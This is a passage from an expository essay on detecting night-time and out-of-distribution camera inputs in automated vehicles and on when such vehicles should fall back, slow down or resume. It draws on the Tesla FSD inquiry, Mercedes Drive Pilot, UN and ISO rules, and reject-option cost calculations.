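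A visibility detector and an OOD detector can therefore give opposite results. If a network was trained only on daylight images, a sharp image of a lit street at night should trigger the OOD detector, but not the visibility detector, since the camera is working well. If the training set included thousands of foggy images, thick fog should not trigger the OOD detector, but it should still trigger the visibility detector because a pedestrian 80 metres away is invisible. Sun glare that was missing from the training set should trigger both.

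Tesla's software seems to be a visibility detector that learns from labelled examples. NHTSA refers to its components as "Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many training images show fog, glare or airborne dust and where the classification threshold lies. If it is a classifier of this kind, it would work best in conditions that Tesla collected and labelled, and wouldn't necessarily react to a clear image that was unusual in some other way. The nine crashes are therefore poor evidence about how well OOD detectors work. They are better evidence about what happens after detection, because an OOD alarm would have to go through the same sequence of recognition, alert and response.

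The limits of FSD's permitted conditions are also unclear. Tesla has written that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has written that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes both statements and asks whether they are accurate. If they were, FSD would have no visibility limit for an alarm to enforce.

### Mercedes and the daylight rule

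Mercedes-Benz decided in advance the conditions in which drivers could use its Drive Pilot system, which allowed them to look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the system in June 2023 for certain highways, in daylight only, at no more than 40 miles an hour. The permit excluded construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog.

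Prohibiting use of the system at night makes darkness easy to handle, because nobody has to estimate how well the network performs on a particular night image. A clock can enforce that rule, but detecting bad weather takes more equipment. Mercedes gave its car a wetness sensor in a wheel well to detect a soaked road, in addition to cameras, radar, lidar and a detailed map that located the car on an approved stretch of road. When the permitted conditions ended, the car gave the driver up to ten seconds to take over. If the driver didn't respond, it switched on the hazard lights and braked to a stop.

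The daylight rule would not have stopped the system from driving in low sun or in dust at noon, the sort of conditions in the Tesla case, so Mercedes still needed sensors to detect those. The rule also shut the system off on clear, well-lit nights when it might have driven well. Mercedes accepted this large and predictable loss of availability to avoid depending on a detector to recognise night.

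Customers may not have found the system worth the price. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, citing weak demand and high costs. Mercedes has since focused more on assistance that the driver must supervise. The daylight rule would have made Drive Pilot of little use to a driver who commutes home after dark in winter, but the rule alone is too simple an explanation, because the speed limit and the short list of roads also restricted the system, and lidar and detailed maps are expensive.

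### What the rules require at the boundary

Germany approved Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. The regulation requires the system to detect every situation in which it must hand control back to the driver, and it sets different deadlines for planned and unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the motorway section ends. For such an event, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before it begins to stop by itself, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

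At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to brake, so it has to make the request about 200 metres before the boundary. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the distance is about 520 metres. Sunset fits this category well. A car limited to daylight could make its request 20 seconds before the cut-off and meet the deadline at either speed, although a sensible designer would allow far more time.

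The regulation gives bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, for which the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the event. This clause doesn't limit how long detection may take. A system that took four seconds to recognise fog and then alerted the driver instantly would comply with it, though those four seconds were the ones that mattered in the example above. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to have strategies for detecting and compensating for environmental conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The approval authority assesses these strategies.

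The clause concerns how far the sensors reach, not whether an image resembles the training data. Arguably, a network that misses pedestrians after dark has a shorter range at night, whatever the camera records. But to find this out, the manufacturer would have to test the network at night, not just the camera.

FSD comes under different UN rules because the driver remains responsible throughout. Under Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, a system should detect when it reaches its limits and inform the driver, who is then the fallback. How authorities apply this to a particular car can be hard to check. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed. The two crashes in the title involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had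 stopped, so the public can't tell whether a visibility alarm was involved in either case.

The wider UN regulation on approving fully automated vehicles was not yet in force in early December 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them, so NHTSA usually has to show a defect after the cars are on the road. That is why the agency is asking in 2026 for detection times that a European authority would expect to discuss before approving an automated system.

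European aviation guidance comes closest to describing an OOD detector. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the limits for which its performance is guaranteed, and to tell users when they don't. These limits cover both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The paper is not binding, and it covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, so it would not cover an aircraft taxiing entirely on its own.

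For camera images, checking the distribution of pixel values is much more useful than checking only their range. Each pixel in a night image has a brightness between 0 and 255, as it does by day, and all of those values also appear in the shadows or highlights of a daytime photograph. A monitor that checked only the range would accept the night image, but one that compared the whole pattern of brightness with the training images could detect that nearly all the pixels were dark at once.

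## Whether to fall back when nothing has failed

Recognising that an image is unusually dark does not determine what the vehicle should do. Every part may be working, and the network's output may be correct. The case for falling back anyway starts from the fact that a system can be unsafe in its present conditions even when no part is broken.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in cars, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards in systems without such faults. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains in its safety case for an automatic pedestrian brake that a car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings badly.

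ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It is either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology, and it causes hazardous behaviour when some condition of the scene triggers it. In one of the standard's examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No part of the car failed at that moment. Its perception was already inaccurate, and the sign triggered the error. A network trained only on daytime images may have a similar weakness that has no effect until dark.

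Automatic braking seems to be a real case of a system that stops helping even though nothing in it has failed. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, reports that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. On unlit roads at night, it made no difference. The crash figures don't show whether the software lacked night-time training or the sensors received too little light. But a breakdown is very unlikely to be the cause, because it would have to recur every night and clear by morning.

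ISO 21448 does not require a failure before a system falls back. Its definition of a fallback also covers a response to the "detection of a functional insufficiency", and its examples are a vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and ice blocking a sensor. An OOD alarm fits this definition imperfectly, because an unfamiliar image is evidence of at most a "potential functional insufficiency", the standard's term for a weakness that no one has yet shown can cause hazardous behaviour.

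*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) followed the standard's process and identified driving in environments unlike the training data as a major hazard. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) defines this type of safety to include countermeasures whenever a system is outside its design boundaries. Neither paper settles how drastic the countermeasure should be.

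### The argument and its decision rule

The argument for an early fallback runs as follows:

1. Good results by day are no evidence of good results at night.
2. If the network fails at night, its confidence and consistency will not reveal the failure.
3. The detector can recognise night.
4. The fallback costs less than the expected harm of continuing.

The vehicle should fall back as soon as the detector identifies night-time inputs, before any error appears, because errors do not always become apparent in time to act on them.

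The comparison of costs has a standard form in the theory of classifiers with a reject option, meaning classifiers that may decline to answer. It goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let $p$ be the chance of a failure if the network stays in control, $H$ the harm that the fallback would avoid, and $C$ the cost of the fallback, including any danger it creates. The vehicle should fall back when

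$$pH > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a failure causes 1,000 units of harm and a fallback causes 5, the vehicle should fall back when the chance of failure is above 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, continuing has an expected harm of 20, four times that of the fallback. At 0.1 per cent, the expected harm of continuing is only 1, so the vehicle should carry on.

Deciding whether to fall back doesn't require knowing $p$ exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Failure chances of 3 per cent and 30 per cent lead to the same decision if both are on the same side of it.

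An engineer can't simply take $p$ from the network's own percentages, though. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule assumes true probabilities and is not appropriate for estimated ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that errors in the estimates stop the rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would not help much at night if the network gives grass misread as paint the same confidence as real paint.

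Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to predict. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't reliably choose between answers, as with overlapping classes, and novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training data. A detector that doesn't use the network can handle novelty, but it gives no information about which familiar images the network is likely to get wrong.

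### How much daytime results show

Networks often generalise, so the claim that daytime results are no evidence about night is too strong. In their system-level view of robotics, Sinha and colleagues report that performance in new conditions often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied data.

In the same study of more than 1,500 crashes, the automatic brakes cut the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on well-lit roads after dark, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). The daytime benefit did not continue on unlit roads, and the daytime figure alone gave no way to predict this difference.

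Even if this objection is right, daytime results put no limit on how badly a network may do at night. This weaker claim is enough for the argument when the threshold for falling back is as low as a 0.5 per cent failure rate, because continuing then requires good evidence that failures are rare.

If ignorance is a reason to stop at night, one could argue that the car should also stop in every new city, since each is unfamiliar to some extent. A lane detector discussed earlier lost far more accuracy on new urban roads than it did at night. I think this objection is partly right, because a new city also calls for tests before anyone relies on the network. But the data from an existing city may already include many similar streets, whereas a training set from clear mornings contains no night-time scenes.

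Night testing provides a much better objection to falling back than a general claim that the network will generalise. A network that failed on 0.5 per cent of night trips would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 600 independent trips without a failure. Completing 600 such trips without a failure is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. The night images are still out of distribution, because the network never trained on them, but that is no longer a good reason to stop.

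The trips have to cover the relevant night-time conditions. Six hundred trips on lit streets would have missed the problem that the crash study found on unlit roads. The institute later began rating pedestrian brakes in the dark, and IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that research tests for the new rating also showed substantial declines in performance. Such tests can reveal a dangerous weakness as easily as they can show that a fear is unjustified. In both cases, they limit the argument from ignorance to conditions that nobody has tested.

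### When the network's own warnings are enough

In several of the experiments described earlier, confidence fell or networks disagreed more as conditions changed, so the claim that confidence and consistency will not reveal a failure is also too strong. A vehicle could keep driving until one of these checks raised an alarm.

Whether it should depends on how reassuring the absence of an alarm is. Suppose the network would fail on 5 per cent of night trips. A confidence check stays quiet on 60 per cent of the trips that end in failure and on 90 per cent of the others. If the check is quiet, the chance of failure is

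$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 3.4\%$$

The check lowers the chance of failure, but that chance is still almost seven times the 0.5 per cent threshold. To bring it below the threshold without more false alarms, the check would have to catch over 91 per cent of failures. In the dark, the small indoor car's confidence was barely better than random guessing at predicting its safety 50 frames ahead, which is far short of what the check would need.

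*PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, finds that existing OOD-based detectors tend to declare a run a failure too early. It also describes FIPER, a monitor that raises the alarm only when an observation is unfamiliar and the robot's choice of actions is unusually uncertain. Requiring both kinds of evidence should prevent many needless stops, but at night it would bring back the original problem, since a network that is confidently wrong would never meet the second condition.

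### What an alarm is worth

Night, at least, is easy to detect, since a clock is enough. The more serious objection to using OOD detection as a trigger for fallback is that detecting darkness is different from detecting failure. Guérin and colleagues found that this difference remains even with a perfect OOD detector.

*MarMot* (2023) measured how often monitors of driving systems raise false alarms on anomalies that cause no misbehaviour. Its own monitor checks whether a system responds consistently to altered copies of an image, such as a mirrored or darkened one. In one set of tests, these consistency checks raised false alarms at rates of 11 to 44 per cent, and a monitor based on an autoencoder did so at 16 and 20 per cent.

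Hodge and colleagues accept that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe. They argue that a developer's safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, guarantees nothing outside the domain of operation it assumes. That justifies caution, but it doesn't provide a probability to put into Chow's rule.

The probability that an alarm is true also depends on how common the unfamiliar condition is. A detector might flag 95 per cent of night trips and 5 per cent of day trips. If 100 of 10,000 trips are at night, it flags 95 of them and 495 of the 9,900 day trips, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are true. If half of the trips are at night, 95 per cent are true.

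"True" here means only that it is dark. The table gives the chance of failure after an alarm for two possible failure rates at night. It assumes that the network fails on 0.1 per cent of day trips and that, within day trips and within night trips, failure is equally likely with or without an alarm.

| Night trips in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Failure chance after an alarm, if 2% of night trips fail | Failure chance after an alarm, if 10% of night trips fail |
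|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 1.9% | 9.5% |

It can be worth acting on a detector's alarms even if most of them are false. When night-time inputs are rare and the failure rate is 10 per cent, 84 per cent of alarms are false, but the chance of failure after an alarm is still more than three times the threshold that justifies a stop. With a 2 per cent failure rate, that chance is just below the threshold.

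When half of the trips are at night, nearly every alarm is correct, but the alarms stop half of the service. The vehicle sets out each evening, detects the dark and falls back. The detector works very well, but it is the wrong tool for this problem because nightfall is predictable.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the same problem with rare conditions for software that detects computer intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it is still unclear in computer security how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. In the example with 1 per cent of trips at night, the rate would have to drop from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent for half of the alarms to be true.

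Real detectors may do worse than the invented one. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) tested a monitor meant for fleets of automated vehicles. The monitor caught 52.9 per cent of anomalies with false alarms on 5 per cent of normal data, and 23.4 per cent with false alarms on 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of the data were anomalous, about 10 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the looser setting and 19 per cent at the stricter one. The stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more than three quarters of the anomalies. The data were not camera images of night, so these figures illustrate the general difficulty of detecting rare events, not how well a monitor would detect night-time inputs.

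### Costs under ignorance

The argument is in tension with itself. If daytime results provide no evidence about performance at night, nobody can calculate the expected harm of continuing at night, or show that it outweighs the downside of falling back.

The best reply is that with a low enough line, even an optimist should fall back. Suppose an engineer thinks the network either copes with darkness as well as with daylight, failing on 0.1 per cent of trips, or copes badly and fails on 20 per cent. If she is 95 per cent sure that it copes well, the overall chance of failure is

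$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1.1\%$$

This is still above 0.5 per cent. She would have to be about 98 per cent sure before it made sense to continue, and it is hard to see what could justify such certainty without night tests.

The figure of 20 per cent is a guess, and a critic could choose a lower one. But the conclusion depends even more on how much worse a failure is than a stop. For a warehouse robot that at worst drops a box, the harm from a failure might be 50 and the harm from stopping 5. The threshold for stopping is then 10 per cent, and the same engineer should let the robot continue even if she is only about 50 per cent sure that it copes. The argument is therefore much stronger for a car among pedestrians than for machines in general.

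A more formal theory seems at first to remove the need for such guesses. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They prove that the best system rejects an input $x$ when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > \varepsilon_1$$

Here $r(x)$ is the expected loss from answering if the input is familiar, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The ratio $g(x)$ compares how common the input is among unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The penalties are $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting a familiar input, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering an unfamiliar one, and $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting an unfamiliar one.

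If an image can occur at night but never by day, $g(x)$ is infinite and the rule always rejects it. That rejection justifies falling back only if answering an unfamiliar input does more harm than rejecting it, as the theorem assumes ($\varepsilon_2 > \varepsilon_3$). The assumption makes sense for a new class of object, but at night the network may well be right. If a failure does 1,000 units of harm and a fallback does 5, the assumption holds only if the network fails on more than 0.5 per cent of night trips, and whether it does is in dispute.

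The comparison should also include the harm the fallback itself can cause. The dragged pedestrian and the blocked streets in San Francisco show that stopping can do far worse than cause a delay. If the harm from stopping in a dark motorway lane is set at 100 instead of 5, the threshold for falling back rises from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The taxiing aircraft is at the other extreme, because stopping on an empty runway loses little more than time.

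### Alternatives to stopping at once

The argument covers only two options, falling back immediately and carrying on as before, but a system usually has others. ISO 21448 lists modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority among the ways to reduce this type of risk. Sinha and colleagues write that a delivery drone with unreliable vision should "land or continue safe operation in a degraded state".

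When the evidence is weak, slowing down is often better than stopping. Suppose that slowing down carries a loss of 1 and avoids 70 per cent of the harm, while stopping carries a loss of 5 and avoids all of it. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, including the harm that remains.

| Chance of failure at normal speed | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5 |
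| 0.5% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 2% | 20.0 | 7.0 | 5 |

Slowing down is the best choice when the risk is between about 0.14 and 1.3 per cent. With this option, the car should respond at a lower risk than before but stop only at a higher one. It could slow down at the first alarm, then check a light sensor before deciding whether to stop. In the example where 1 per cent of trips are at night, an alarm from a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the probability of darkness from 16 to 78 per cent.

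The operator can often refuse a trip that would run into the night before it starts. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classes inputs outside the ODD as "unsafe-known" and inputs outside the training distribution as "unsafe-unknown". Developers who know they have no night data can move night from the second group to the first by excluding it from the ODD. A passenger who has not yet left can call a taxi, and no vehicle stops in traffic. If a refusal counts as a loss of 2 instead of 5, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.2 per cent.

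Refusal still leaves the operator without a night service, and it can't help with a condition nobody predicted. Hodge and colleagues likewise object that confining systems to their specified domain limits their usefulness and prevents them from moving into new settings.

A different sensor could keep the service running by making failures less likely. If the camera network fails on 5 per cent of night trips, a lidar system would have to prevent nine in ten of those failures just to bring the rate down to 0.5 per cent. That may be realistic for avoiding obstacles, but not for reading traffic lights.

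Night is predictable, so the best long-term response is to collect night data and retrain. Sinha and colleagues caution that just adding new recordings to the training set may leave misleading clues in place and do little for very rare failures. Fleets also record more than they can store or label, so developers have to choose which recordings to use. They could start with the scenes where the network is most uncertain, but this would under-represent its confident mistakes. Adding a random sample of night trips would help to correct that.

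A vehicle that stops at every dark image won't collect much night data. A human could drive it at night while the network runs without controlling the car, so engineers can compare the network's outputs with what was actually there. They must then update both the network and the detector. If the detector still compares images with the old daytime set, it will keep stopping the car at night even after the network has learned to handle night driving.

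### Who should set the costs

The 0.5 per cent threshold came from two numbers that someone had to choose. If a manufacturer valued the harm at 100 instead of 1,000, its cars would not fall back until the chance of failure reached 5 per cent, even with the same network and detector.

ISO 21448 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition it takes from ISO 26262. Manufacturers therefore can't simply choose how much risk to accept. They have to turn the definition into an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, and the standard suggests that they could base it on traffic statistics. But this leaves open which statistics to use, and a car that matches the average driver over a whole year could be much worse than the average driver on unlit roads.

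Passengers complain to the operator about needless stops, but a pedestrian bears most of the harm when a car fails to stop, so an operator left to itself may set the threshold for fallback too high. It may also underestimate the harm its stopped cars do to other people, such as the crew of a blocked ambulance. A public authority should therefore set the limits on harm to people outside the vehicle, and the operator can decide how to meet them with the least disruption to its service.

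A March 2022 petition offers some precedent for asking regulators to do this. In it, the same insurers' institute and a sister organisation asked the US government to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark as well as in daylight (IIHS, *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*, 2022). More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes occur on unlit roads at night, so daytime tests alone would have missed a large part of the problem.

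Franc and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to put injuries and delays on a single scale, and they offer an alternative that doesn't need one. An authority sets the minimum share of familiar inputs that a system must accept and the maximum share of unfamiliar inputs that it may accept, and the developer minimises errors within those limits. For example, a car might have to complete at least 95 per cent of its daytime trips and drive through at most 1 per cent of untested conditions. Choosing those percentages still requires a judgement about harm and inconvenience.

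Whether an event counts as an anomaly can depend on who decides. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) counted an event as anomalous if its cost was in the top 5 per cent of the predicted range, a common cut-off in statistics. The person who labelled the data defined anomalies more broadly, so a detector calibrated to miss fewer than 5 per cent of anomalies missed a larger share of those the person had labelled. A cut-off at roughly the top 35 per cent matched the human labels best. The researchers suggest that a designer may accept more false alarms because a miss can be dangerous, but to make that choice well, the designer must first settle what counts as a miss.

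### Giving control back

Staying in the fallback indefinitely is needlessly disruptive if the cause was a short tunnel, but leaving it too soon returns control to a network that still can't be trusted. Chow's rule also applies to this decision. The network should resume once the chance of failure, multiplied by the harm, is less than the loss from staying in the fallback.

One quiet detector reading is poor evidence that the danger has passed. Suppose there is a 95 per cent probability that the car is still in the dark. At the error rates used above, the detector stays quiet on 5 per cent of dark readings and 95 per cent of light ones, so one quiet reading lowers the probability of darkness only to 50 per cent. A second lowers it to 5 per cent and a third to about 0.3 per cent.

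If the network fails on 10 per cent of dark trips and 0.1 per cent of light ones, the chance of failure after two readings without an alarm is still about 0.6 per cent. After three it is about 0.13 per cent, which is below the 0.5 per cent threshold. These figures hold only if the readings are independent. Three successive frames from the same camera may all have the same fault, and an autoencoder can give nearly black images a low anomaly score for as long as the car stays in the dark.

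Deciding when to resume is easier if the cause of the alarm is known. If a map shows that the car has left the tunnel and a light sensor reads full daylight, the car can resume normal speed after a short delay, which prevents rapid switching back and forth under a row of bridges. If nobody knows the cause, the end of the alarm shows only that the latest images look ordinary again, and a person should review the recording before the vehicle carries passengers. If nightfall caused the alarm, the cause will last until morning. The network should get control back before then only if tests on similar nights have shown that it can drive safely.
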